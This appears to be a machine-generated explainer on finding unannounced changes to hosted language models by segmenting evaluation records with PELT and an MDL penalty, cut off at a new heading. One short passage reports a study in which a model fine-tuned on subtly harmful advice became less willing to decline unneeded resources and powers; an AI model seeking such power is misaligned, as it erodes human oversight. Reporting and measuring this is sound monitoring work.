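# Finding silent updates to a deployed AI model with penalised change-point detection (PELT and the MDL penalty)

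## What a silent update is and what segmentation can show

Most people and companies that use a large language model send requests to a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which runs the model and returns the answers. Software sends these requests through an API (application programming interface), and each request includes the model's name. The provider controls everything behind that name and can change it without changing the name.

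A *silent update* is an unannounced change in a deployed model's behaviour. It may be deliberate, such as a new version released in secret, or accidental, such as a bug on a few servers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software libraries, whose users receive numbered versions, test them and decide when to switch.

One way to look for silent updates after the fact is to keep a dated record of a model's performance and use an algorithm to divide the record wherever performance shifts. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) is a fast algorithm for finding the best set of cuts, and the minimum description length (MDL) rule determines how many cuts the data justify. Statisticians know both tools well, but no published study appears to have used them together on evaluation results or user votes to find silent updates. The case for doing so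 rests on calculations and on tests in related problems.

### Model names and what can change behind them

A model name is either an *alias*, which the provider may point at new versions, or a *pinned snapshot*, which is meant to stay fixed and usually includes a date. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the alias `gpt-5` beside the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

Providers often change the model behind an alias, and they usually announce it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of the model behind `chat-latest` on 6 August and 7 October. Google changes the model behind its `latest` aliases with every new release, and promises two weeks' notice by email of breaking changes. Users can still lose track. In the OpenAI forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to its current snapshot.

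You can't reliably tell from the format of a model's name whether it is an alias or a pinned snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a pinned snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one snapshot, the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

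Pinning a model doesn't prevent every change either. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration of an existing model name. But it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that users may notice small differences when they do. Google promises less, saying only that its stable models "usually don't change".

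A provider can change a deployed model in many ways. It can fine-tune the weights (train them further on new examples) or replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. It can also quantise the model, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that it costs less to run. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that some providers might quantise models quietly, or switch to lighter ones when traffic peaks. A provider can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Metaxa and Engler (2026) say in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that companies disclose such edits inconsistently.

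Routing is a less obvious source of silent change. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a system in which a router picks a fast model or a slower reasoning model for each request, and a mini version takes over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI continuously trains the router on user behaviour, so the mix of models behind the GPT-5 name can drift without a release.

Changes to the serving software can also alter a model's output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists graphics-card drivers, compiler settings and requests misdirected to badly configured servers among the things that can affect it. Some serving changes are meant to leave output as it was. On 3 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. On 25 September, however, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding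 bug that had been degrading the image understanding of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI announced both changes, but if it had not announced the September fix, customers would have found that a model with the same name had become better at understanding images.

### Why the date matters

Chauvin and colleagues name developers, researchers and regulators as groups that rely on a model staying the same. Each group needs to know more than that something changed at some point.

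A developer whose product has started to fail can compare the date of the change with the history of their own code and work out which past outputs need rechecking. A researcher whose experiment ran across the change has mixed two models in one data set, and the date shows where to split it. The researcher can rarely rerun the first half. As Metaxa and Engler point out, nobody can find out later how a model would have answered a question nobody asked it at the time. A regulator who assessed a system in March needs to know whether the public was still using that system in June and, if not, when it changed.

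Silent updates do not seem to be rare. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked the probabilities that models assign to their output on 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes.

### Cutting a pass rate into segments

Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions every day, drawn at random from a large fixed pool, and marks each answer right or wrong. The pass rate stays near 81% for the first 30 days and near 67% for the next 30.

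The 6,000 marks, in time order, form a *stream*. A *change-point* is a time when the stream's distribution changes, which here is the end of day 30. Change-points divide the stream into *segments*, and the method treats behaviour within each segment as constant. This stream has two segments.

The drop would be visible on a chart but noisy, because models usually pick their words partly at random and the questions change each day. Chance alone moves a daily score by about four points either way at the 81% level and by nearly five at the 67% level. A single day at 74% could belong to either segment, so the auditor needs a rule and can't rely on the chart alone.

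The rule starts from a *segment cost*, a number that is lower when a constant pass rate fits the segment better. The cost here is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting constant rate gives to the outcomes in the segment. Suppose the pass rate averages exactly 81% over the first 30 days and 67% over the next 30. One segment covering all 60 days has a cost of 3,438.3, while two segments cut after day 30 have a total cost of 3,361.2. Cutting after day 27 instead gives 3,374.6, because the second segment then includes three days with the higher pass rate and a constant rate fits it less well. Comparing the totals for different cuts therefore picks out a date, which here is the end of day 30.

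The total cost alone cannot determine how many cuts to make. Suppose that the model passed 81.6% of questions in the first 15 days and 80.4% in the next 15, a difference well within chance. A second cut after day 15 still lowers the total, by about 0.35, because two rates can fit random variation more closely than one. Haynes, Eckley and Fearnhead (2014), in *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems*, note that for many cost functions another change-point always reduces the total. If the auditor cuts after every mark, making 5,999 change-points, each segment holds one outcome and a rate of 0% or 100% fits it perfectly. The total cost is then zero, but the auditor has learned nothing.

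The remedy is a *penalty*, a price for each extra change-point. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011), the paper that introduced PELT, describes its purpose as "to guard against over fitting". Write $C$ for the cost of a segment, $m$ for the number of change-points and $\beta$ for the price of one. The method then looks for the cuts that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } i) + \beta m .$$

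With a price of 10, chosen only for illustration, the example comes out like this:

| Cuts | Total segment cost | Cost plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,438.3 | 3,438.3 |
| After day 30 | 3,361.2 | 3,371.2 |
| After days 15 and 30 | 3,360.9 | 3,380.9 |
| After every mark | 0 | 59,990 |

The single cut after day 30 is the best choice. It reduces the misfit by about 77 and adds a penalty of 10, while the cut after day 15 reduces the misfit by only a third of a unit for the same penalty. Much depends on the size of the penalty. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, explain that too small a penalty yields change-points that are only noise, and too large a penalty leaves only the biggest changes, or none. The MDL rule sets the penalty from the amount of data instead of leaving it to the analyst's judgement.

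The method has to estimate the number of change-points and their positions together. Adding cuts one at a time, and stopping when the next improves the fit by less than the penalty for a cut, can miss real changes. For example, consider a model that runs at 81% for 60 days except for a bad spell at 67% from day 31 to day 40. The best single cut improves the fit by about 9.7, just under the penalty of 10, so an auditor using this approach would stop at once and report no change. Cutting at both ends of the bad spell improves the fit by about 44.7, well above the combined penalty of 20.

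The method assumes that behaviour changes in steps. If a provider moves its traffic to a new version over a week, behaviour changes gradually, but the method can only fit one step or a few successive ones. Each date it gives is then a point within the rollout.

### Offline and online detection

PELT is an *offline detection* method, meaning it analyses a record once it is complete. *Online detection* raises an alarm as data arrive, and its designers have to trade speed against false alarms. *gridcp* (2026), a paper on a Python package for fast online detection, points out that an offline test can in principle be rerun after every new observation, so the distinction is not strict. The package limits the computation this requires by testing only a small, shifting set of candidate dates.

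The advantage of offline analysis is hindsight. At the end of day 31 in the example, an online detector has 100 marks from after the drop. An auditor who waits until day 60 has 3,000, and can compare the marks before and after every candidate date. The product keeps failing during that wait, so a company that wants to pull a faulty model the same afternoon needs an online detector. Offline segmentation suits someone who is reconstructing what happened or checking a provider's account of it.

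### Whether, when and why

An auditor who suspects a silent update wants to know whether the outcomes changed, when they changed, and whether the model caused the change. The auditor can use segmentation to answer the first two questions, but not the third.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) distinguishes *testing* whether there is any change from *localisation*, which means estimating where the changes lie. An auditor can be nearly certain of a drop and still unsure of its date by several days. Truong and colleagues note that the gap between the true and estimated change-points, counted in observations, does not generally shrink to zero as the record grows. Marks from months away help to estimate the pass rates before and after the change, but only marks near the change help to locate it exactly.

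An unchanged pass rate also doesn't show that the model's responses are unchanged, because the rate is a single number computed from one pool of questions. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which two services are the same only if they give the same distribution of responses to every possible prompt. When Chishti and colleagues compared several Claude models on 25 coding prompts, results on the database and login tasks held steady, while results on tasks that required strictly formatted output drifted. A pooled score would have diluted that drift, and a gain on one kind of task can completely cancel a loss on another.

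Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, which they took to suggest a silent change in infrastructure. That is possible, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and they list normal randomness among the possible causes. A longer stream would help to rule out randomness, but it would not show whether the weights, a safety filter or a server caused the change.

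A cut also would not show that the provider had changed anything, because PELT uses only the outcomes and their order. If the auditor's grading script broke after day 30 and began to fail correct answers, the outcomes could look exactly as they would after a bad system prompt, and PELT would make the same cut on the same day. To tell these causes apart, the auditor needs evidence from outside the stream, such as a *frozen reference*, which is a model known not to change that answers the same questions over the same 60 days and goes through the same grader.

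## Collecting a stream of outcomes that can be segmented

PELT can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test, so the auditor has to decide how to collect the stream before the first day and then stick to that method.

### The same questions or fresh ones

In the example, the auditor drew 100 new questions from a pool every day. Asking the same 100 every day gives a less noisy stream. To see why, call one round of the test a *batch*, let $p_i$ be the chance that the model passes question $i$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these chances over the $n$ questions. If the auditor asks each question once, the number of passes has variance

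$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \;=\; n\bar p(1-\bar p)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-\bar p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the binomial variance, which is correct when the auditor draws every question afresh from a large pool. The second term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. A fixed batch is equally hard every day, which removes the noise that comes from drawing an easier or harder batch by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this *data noise*, and the noise that remains, from the model answering the same question differently, *prediction noise*.

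Suppose the model always passes 60 of the 100 questions, always fails 10, and passes each of the other 30 with a chance of 70%. The average is 81%, as before. With fresh questions each day, the daily score has a binomial variance of 15.4, or a standard deviation of 3.9 points. With fixed questions, only the 30 uncertain ones add variance, so the variance is 6.3 and the standard deviation is 2.5 points.

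On real tests the difference can be bigger. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked four small open models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, and put each question to each model ten times. Differences between questions accounted for 73.5% of the variance in Llama 3.1's marks and 95.8% in Qwen 3's. With fixed questions, the noise variance is therefore only about 27% and 4% of the binomial variance, respectively. A formula for question difficulty that Wang fitted to many tests implies a smaller reduction, of about half.

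A segment cost based on the binomial distribution therefore overstates the noise in a fixed-question stream. It will rarely produce a false cut but will miss real changes. In the 100-question example, a small real shift improves the fit by only about 41% as much as it should. The auditor can correct for this when setting the segment cost.

Fixed questions have drawbacks. A drop on the same 100 questions proves that behaviour changed on those questions, but it is weaker evidence of a change on others. A provider could also recognise the repeated queries and serve a consistent model only to the auditor. Chauvin and colleagues raise this possibility in their work on log probabilities, but note that the inconsistency could show up elsewhere and would damage the provider's reputation. An occasional batch of fresh questions is a reasonable safeguard if the auditor keeps it in a separate stream,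 because swapping questions within a stream can create a change-point even when the model hasn't changed.

### Questions that never vary

A small change in the model barely affects its pass rate on a question it always passes, so such a question is of little use even though it adds no noise. Suppose an update shifts the log-odds of passing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by a small amount $\delta$ on every question. The pass rate then moves by about $\delta\,p(1-p)$, while the standard deviation of one answer is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The evidence per answer grows with the square of the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation, which is $\delta^2 p(1-p)$, so a question with a 50% pass rate gives about 25 times as much evidence as one at 99%.

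Two studies of other problems support this. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compares training runs of one small model that differ only in their random seed. On the MMLU test, results varied most between runs on questions where the right answer scored barely higher than the best wrong one. Chauvin and colleagues, in their work on detecting changes cheaply, proved a more extreme version of this for models that pick their words with almost no randomness. Even a tiny change in such a model is detectable when two words are tied as the most likely first word, but a small change is nearly undetectable when one word is the clear favourite.

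Questions that never vary can still help detect large changes, so it would be a mistake to throw them all out. Llama 3 always passed or always failed 1,430 of Cacioli's 2,000 questions, and at least 382 of those gave a different result at least once under Llama 3.1, though chance explains some of these differences. An auditor can run a pilot, keep most of the questions with middling pass rates and retain a few easy and hard ones to catch large changes. The pilot answers should stay out of the stream, because questions that looked middling partly by luck will move back towards their true rates afterwards, which could look like a change on the first day.

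### Repeats

With a fixed set of questions, asking each one $K$ times divides the variance of the average score by $K$. Asking $K$ times as many questions of the same kind has the same effect, so 500 calls give the same precision either way. More questions cover more of the model's behaviour, while repeats show which questions' scores changed. Cacioli estimates that three answers per question are enough to measure differences between questions with a reliability of 0.9, where 1 means no measurement noise. If each run uses fresh questions, repeats are a less efficient use of calls, because they reduce only the prediction noise, while extra questions also reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

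Repeats also help when the auditor compares two periods question by question. Wang gives the example of a model that passes half of the 164 coding problems in HumanEval. Two models tested on different problem sets of that size must differ by about 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Using the same problems for both lowers this to 8 points, and averaging several answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. A model before and after a silent update is probably a closer match than most pairs of models, so the gain could be even larger.

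### When to ask

Demand for hosted models follows daily and weekly cycles. In data from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), requests are lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and peak between 3 and 4 in the afternoon, with the busiest periods on weekdays. If a provider serves a lighter model at busy times to save computing power, scores could follow the same cycles.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for periodic changes in performance by asking a pinned snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term drift, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the average scores to daily and weekly cycles.

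The evidence for those cycles is weaker than it looks. The study found six peaks among nearly 90 frequencies, but each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, so about four peaks would be expected by chance. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of about 0.082. The published figures imply about 0.083, so a cycle could explain very little of the variation.

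The advice to spread the measurements evenly over whole weeks is still sensible. Four questions an hour cost about the same as 100 at noon every day, and they let the auditor date a change to within hours if it is large enough. If the auditor always asks the easy questions first and segments the individual marks, PELT may find a false change in the middle of every batch. Shuffling the questions or segmenting the batch totals avoids this.

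### Temperature and reasoning

*Temperature* is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On the coding test CRUXEval, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2. Combining fixed questions with a low temperature therefore gives a stream with very little noise, but it also makes questions more likely to always pass or always fail. When Cacioli compared the two Llama versions at temperature zero with one answer per question, 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed under repeated sampling showed no change.

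Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a model's output can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. The safest choice is usually to keep the temperature constant at the value the auditor's own product uses.

The setting for step-by-step reasoning can matter even more. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would turn down resources and powers it didn't need. The model turned them down about as often as a version trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, but 30 percentage points less often when it was off. If users run a model both ways, an auditor needs a separate series of outcomes for each setting.

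### What to log

Each record needs the exact time, the model name in the request and any model name in the response. The name in the response is useful because providers rarely document where their aliases point. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only two of nine providers publish a central list matching aliases to dated snapshots. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions.

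The auditor should also save the system prompt, every setting, the full response and the version of the test software. The version matters because the tests themselves can break. For example, the *Maintenance Mode Policy* of HELM, an open-source framework for evaluating language models, says that the framework has had only volunteer maintenance since 1 June 2026 and that some of its tests may break as outside APIs change.

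If a language model grades the answers, it should be a fixed version and not an alias, or the grader could itself be silently updated. Kaplan's grader, an open model, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons. Kaplan also notes that a grader's biases largely cancel when the same grader scores the answers before and after a change. An auditor who has saved the responses can regrade the whole stream if the grader has to be replaced.

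The log needs a separate column for failed calls. If the ten hardest questions in the 100-question example start to time out and the auditor's script drops them, the model passes 81 of 90 and its score jumps to 90%, although it has not improved. Counting failures as wrong answers would instead make an outage look like a worse model. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on one task over five days and plotted only the successful runs. The averages were fairly stable, but five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday. The paper judged this to be ordinary fluctuation, and an auditor can only make that judgement if the log includes the failures.

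Errors can also help date a change. Chauvin and colleagues found that between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to reject requests with very short output limits for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. If a batch is missing, the auditor should leave the gap. Tschisgale and Wulff filled a one-day gap with the overall average. This did little harm to their search for cycles, but doing the same in a segmentation would add invented outcomes.

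### Running a frozen reference

An open-weight model on the auditor's own hardware works well as the frozen reference, provided the auditor also freezes the software that runs it. The reference should answer during the same hours as the model under study and pass a fair share of the questions. If it passes none, a grader that starts rejecting correct answers won't show up in its score.

A frozen model's score still varies a little. Kaplan ran an unmodified model in every session, and its scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about that much, so the servers may not have contributed to the difference. The auditor needs several weeks of reference scores to learn how much variation is normal, and can later use them to help identify the cause of a change.

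### What an average hides

Cacioli's study shows how far gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. It compared Llama 3 with 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 3, and counted a question as changed if its pass rate moved by more than the estimated measurement noise. The right-hand columns of the table leave out questions that both versions always passed or always failed.

| Pair | Average score | Improved, all 2,000 | Deteriorated, all 2,000 | Questions left | Improved, of those left | Deteriorated, of those left |
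|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% | 952 | 33.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% | 652 | 46.9% | 39.0% |

The exact shares should be read with some caution. The Llama figures are inconsistent, because 33.7% of 952 is 321 questions but 11.0% of 2,000 is 220, and the two counts should match since the questions left out had not changed. The noise estimate is also the same for every question. For Llama, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as a change, but chance alone produces a difference at least that large about half the time on a question with a true pass rate of 50%.

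The opposite movements are still hard to attribute to chance, which usually produces far smaller shifts. Among the questions classed as changed, the median shift was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. These were announced releases of small models, so a minor silent update may change fewer answers.

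Kaplan found a similar problem in an early trial. A combined score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after harmful fine-tuning, although the score for one of them, self-interest, fell by about 18 points. In a repeat with new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

Whether to split the stream depends on which groups of questions the auditor expects an update to affect. With 500 questions in five equal groups with similar noise, a 10-point drop in one group lowers the combined score by only 2 points, and the drop stands out from the noise about 2.2 times as clearly in the group's own series. If all five groups drop together, the combined series shows the drop more clearly by the same factor. Separate series make sense when an update could plausibly affect one group and spare or improve another, and each group has enough outcomes to show a change that matters; otherwise,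 one combined series is better.

The auditor should define the groups in advance, by subject or, as Chishti and colleagues propose, by the kind of failure that would matter in use. Grouping questions by how their results changed in another model's update won't help, because the changes in Cacioli's two pairs were almost unrelated. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* page describes a live monitor that works this way, running a separate detector on each of three test suites and never combining them. Several series can still share one set of change-points if the segment cost is the sum of their misfits.

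### Running costs

A stream is only useful if it continues past the change. DailyBench, a monitor that Jacob Phillips built in 2025, tested five models four times a day. According to Chauvin and colleagues, it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. At that rate, each run cost 25 cents per model, and a full year would have cost about $1,800. Its questions came from a version of HELM Lite, a benchmark already designed to cost less to run. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) announcement, the benchmark uses one random selection of worked examples instead of the three its predecessor used, which makes individual results noisier.

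The length of the answers greatly affects the price. Chauvin and colleagues calculated that asking 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour, with answers of at most five tokens (word fragments), would cost $332 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices they used. Asking them once a day would cost about $14 a year, or about $450 if each answer ran to 1,000 tokens. Tracking the log probabilities of a single token every hour costs only 14 cents a year, but the auditor can't tell from them whether the answers got better or worse.

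The easiest way to save money is to drop most of the questions whose outcomes never vary. In Cacioli's study these made up 52% of the test for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair, so dropping most of them would let an auditor run the monitor about twice as long for the same money.

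## Setting the segment cost and the MDL penalty

To replace the arbitrary penalty of 10 in the 60-day example, an auditor needs a segment cost that suits the kind of outcome, and a price for each change-point in the same units as that cost. Both are easiest to follow on a record short enough to check by hand. Suppose that an auditor puts 50 questions to a model at noon on each of ten days, with these results:

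| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41 | 40 | 42 | 39 | 41 | 33 | 34 | 32 | 35 | 33 |

The model passed 203 of 250 questions (81.2%) in the first five days and 167 of 250 (66.8%) in the last five, for a total of 370 of 500 (74%). The drop suggests a cut after day five, but whether the data justify it depends on how the auditor counts time.

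### Right-or-wrong outcomes

Suppose segment $j$ contains $n_j$ outcomes, of which $k_j$ are passes. If the model passes each question with the same chance $p$, the probability of that exact run of passes and failures is $p^{k_j}(1-p)^{n_j-k_j}$. The value of $p$ that makes this largest is the observed pass rate, $\hat p_j = k_j/n_j$. Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the segment cost:

$$C_j = -k_j \ln \hat p_j - (n_j-k_j)\ln(1-\hat p_j) = n_j H(\hat p_j), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

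$H$ is the *entropy* of the pass rate, a measure of how unpredictable each outcome is. It is zero when the model always passes or always fails, and peaks at 0.693 when the pass rate is 50%. Natural logarithms give the cost in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

With the ten days as a single segment, the cost is 500 × 0.5731, or 286.5 nats. With a cut after day five, the two segments have costs of 120.8 and 158.9, for a total of 279.7. The cut lowers the total cost by 6.8 nats, so the observed outcomes are about 900 times as probable with two pass rates as with one. The next-best single cut, after day four, lowers the cost by only 4.4 nats.

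An auditor who kept only the daily totals would get the same gain. The probability of a total includes the number of orders in which the passes could have occurred, but that number is the same for every segmentation, so it cancels.

### Averaged scores

Some tests give partial credit, so each batch produces an average score instead of a count of passes. An average of many answers is roughly normally distributed, which suggests the Gaussian cost

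$$C_j = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t \in j}(x_t-\bar x_j)^2 ,$$

where $x_t$ is the score of batch $t$, $\bar x_j$ is the segment's mean score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a batch score when nothing has changed. If a cut separates $a$ batches from $b$ batches and their means differ by $\Delta$, it gains $\frac{ab}{a+b}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$.

The auditor first has to estimate $\sigma^2$, but can't use the variance of the whole record because it includes the changes. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) recommends using the differences between neighbouring scores instead. Changes distort only the few differences that straddle them, and these have little effect on a robust measure of spread, such as the median absolute deviation. The *fastcpd* software package (Li and Zhang, 2024) uses the average squared difference, which is more sensitive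 to them. For the ten daily totals, the robust method gives a variance of 4.4. The average squared difference gives 5.6, and the drop from 41 to 33 accounts for 64% of that.

The Gaussian cost can also correct for a fixed set of questions. With 50 fresh questions a day and a pass rate of 74%, the binomial variance of a daily total is 9.6, and the Gaussian gain is 6.7 nats, almost the same as before. If the auditor asks the same 50 questions every day, the two smaller variances estimated above raise the gain to between 11.7 and 14.7 nats.

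The scores in the table look like those of a fixed set of questions, because fresh questions would give scores this steady within each half only about three times in 1,000. Ten days are too few to estimate a variance well, so a pilot with repeated answers would give a better estimate. The auditor can then keep the right-or-wrong cost and divide it by the ratio of the true variance to the binomial variance, which was 0.41 in the earlier 100-question example. For simpler arithmetic, the rest of this section treats the questions as fresh and uses the gain of 6.8.

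An auditor could instead give each segment its own variance, which would also detect a model that becomes more erratic without getting better or worse on average. But a few identical scores in a row have zero variance, which makes their cost minus infinity. The variance example in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* requires at least two observations per segment, but daily pass counts often repeat, so an auditor would need a longer minimum.

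### Several series

To make several series share one set of change-points, the auditor adds up their costs:

$$C_j = \sum_{s} n_{js}\,H(\hat p_{js}),$$

where $s$ runs over the series. Suppose that half of the 50 daily questions are about coding and half about law. After day five, the pass rate falls from 80% to 60% on coding and rises from 60% to 80% on law. The pooled pass rate stays at 70%, so a cut gains nothing in the pooled series. In the summed version each series gains 6.0 nats, for a total of 12.1.

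For averaged scores, the equivalent cost is the sum of the squared deviations over all the series, each divided by twice the variance of its series. This treats the series as independent, so if a slow afternoon on the provider's servers lowers two scores, the sum counts the same disturbance twice. Li and Zhang's cost for several Gaussian series avoids this by using the full covariance matrix, which records how strongly the series move together. Head-to-head votes need a different cost, based on the Bradley-Terry model of competitors' strengths.

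### Deriving the price from a code length

The minimum description length (MDL) rule chooses the segmentation that lets the record of outcomes be sent in the shortest message. The message first describes the segmentation, then gives the outcomes in a code based on each segment's pass rate. Another cut is worthwhile if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first.

Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing models this way. In 2006, Davis, Lee and Rodriguez-Yam applied the idea to change-points in time series where each value depends on earlier ones. *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026) first collects more candidate change-points than it needs, then uses an MDL criterion to choose among them. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz derive a simpler version for a constant signal with Gaussian noise, and the same steps work for pass rates.

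The message starts with the number of change-points, $m$, which takes about $\ln(m+1)$ nats to encode. Davis and his co-authors originally wrote $\ln m$, but this is minus infinity at $m = 0$, so the method would always choose no changes. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz report that Davis confirmed the correction to them in 2019. The uncorrected term still appears in later work, including Li and Zhang's definition.

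The message then gives the position of each change. Specifying one of the record's $T$ time steps takes $\ln T$ nats, so $m$ positions take $m \ln T$ nats. The last segment needs no position because it ends where the record ends.

Rissanen showed that encoding an estimate based on $n_j$ observations, here a pass rate, takes about $\frac12\ln n_j$ nats, because decimal places finer than the estimate's own error are useless. For example, a pass rate of 81.2% from 250 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so there is no point in sending it as 81.2000%. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_j}$, so the number of rates worth telling apart grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n_j}$, and the logarithm of $\sqrt{n_j}$ is $\frac12\ln n_j$.

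The outcomes themselves complete the message. By a result of Claude Shannon's, the best code for an outcome with probability $p$ takes $-\ln p$ nats, so the outcomes in a segment take exactly $C_j$. Adding everything up gives the criterion:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\Big(C_j+\tfrac12\ln n_j\Big) + m\ln T + \ln(m+1).$$

In penalised segmentation, $\frac12 \ln n_j$ is part of the segment cost, and $\ln T$ is the fixed penalty for each change. The last term depends on the total number of changes, so it fits in neither, and the search has to handle it separately.

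If a segment with $n$ outcomes splits into parts with $a$ and $b$ outcomes, the description of the segmentation grows by

$$\ln T+\tfrac12\ln\frac{ab}{n},$$

plus a small amount for the higher number of changes. With several series, each one needs its own second term, but they share the position. In the coding and law example with ten time steps, the price is 6.4 nats, well below the gain of 12.1. Splitting the questions in two isn't free, however. If both subjects had fallen together from 81.2% to 66.8%, the total gain would still have been only 6.8 nats, while a single pooled series would have had a price of 4.7.

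### Days or outcomes

In the ten-day record, the second pass rate adds $\frac12\ln(250\times250/500)$, or 2.4 nats, to the penalty. The position of the change adds an amount that depends on the unit of time the auditor chooses. If changes can fall only between days, $T$ is 10, the position adds 2.3 nats and the total penalty is 4.7. The gain of 6.8 exceeds this, so the auditor accepts the cut. If a change can fall after any of the 500 outcomes, the position adds 6.2 nats and the total is 8.6, so the auditor rejects the same cut on the same data. Including the term for the number of changes adds $\ln 2$, or 0.7, to both penalties and changes neither decision.

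The shorter code for a change point's position is right for this record. The auditor asks all 50 questions at noon, so a silent update almost certainly falls between two batches, and the order of the questions within a batch contains no information about its date. Only nine cuts are possible, and a code with room for 499 would waste most of its length on positions that the search never considers. *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* (2015) explains that MDL treats bounded whole numbers, unbounded whole numbers and real numbers differently. A position is a bounded whole number, so its code length depends on how many positions are possible.

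The false-alarm rates support this choice. If the pass rate never changes and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine possible cuts lowers the segment cost by more than its penalty is at most about 2.4%. That is strict enough for most purposes. Coding positions among all 500 outcomes would reduce the chance to below 0.04%, but the auditor would miss many real changes for little benefit.

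For the pass rates, by contrast, the auditor should count outcomes, not days, in the $\frac12\ln n_j$ terms. By Rissanen's rule, the 250 outcomes from five days can distinguish about 16 pass rates, whereas five observations could distinguish only about two. Counting days throughout would reduce the penalty to 2.8 nats and raise the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 22%. Asking more questions a day wouldn't lower that limit, because the penalty would stay the same.

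The closest published criterion counts both in time periods. Sheng, Liu and Kang (2024), in *Change-point analysis for binomial autoregressive model with application to price stability counts*, study counts with a fixed maximum, such as the number of 17 European Union countries with inflation below 2% in a given month. Their proofs let the number of periods grow while the maximum count stays fixed, so the difference becomes negligible, but it matters for an auditor with a few days of large batches.

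A finer unit can suit a different collection plan, such as one that spreads the questions over the day so that the auditor can date a change to the hour. Ten days then contain about 240 possible positions for a cut, so encoding a position takes 5.5 nats and the penalty for a cut in the middle rises to 7.9 nats. A cut at midnight after day five would no longer pass, although a cut at another hour might fit better. The auditor can instead segment the daily totals with the lower penalty and accept a date that is accurate only to the day. Either choice is reasonable if the auditor makes it before seeing the results. Searching every outcome for the best cut but applying the penalty for days would produce too many false changes.

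The penalty also grows with the length of the record. After a year of daily batches, encoding the position of a cut takes 5.9 nats instead of 2.3, which compensates for the many more places where chance could look like a change. In the 60-day example, with 100 questions a day, the full MDL penalty for the cut is 8.4 nats, close to the illustrative 10.

### Units in the software

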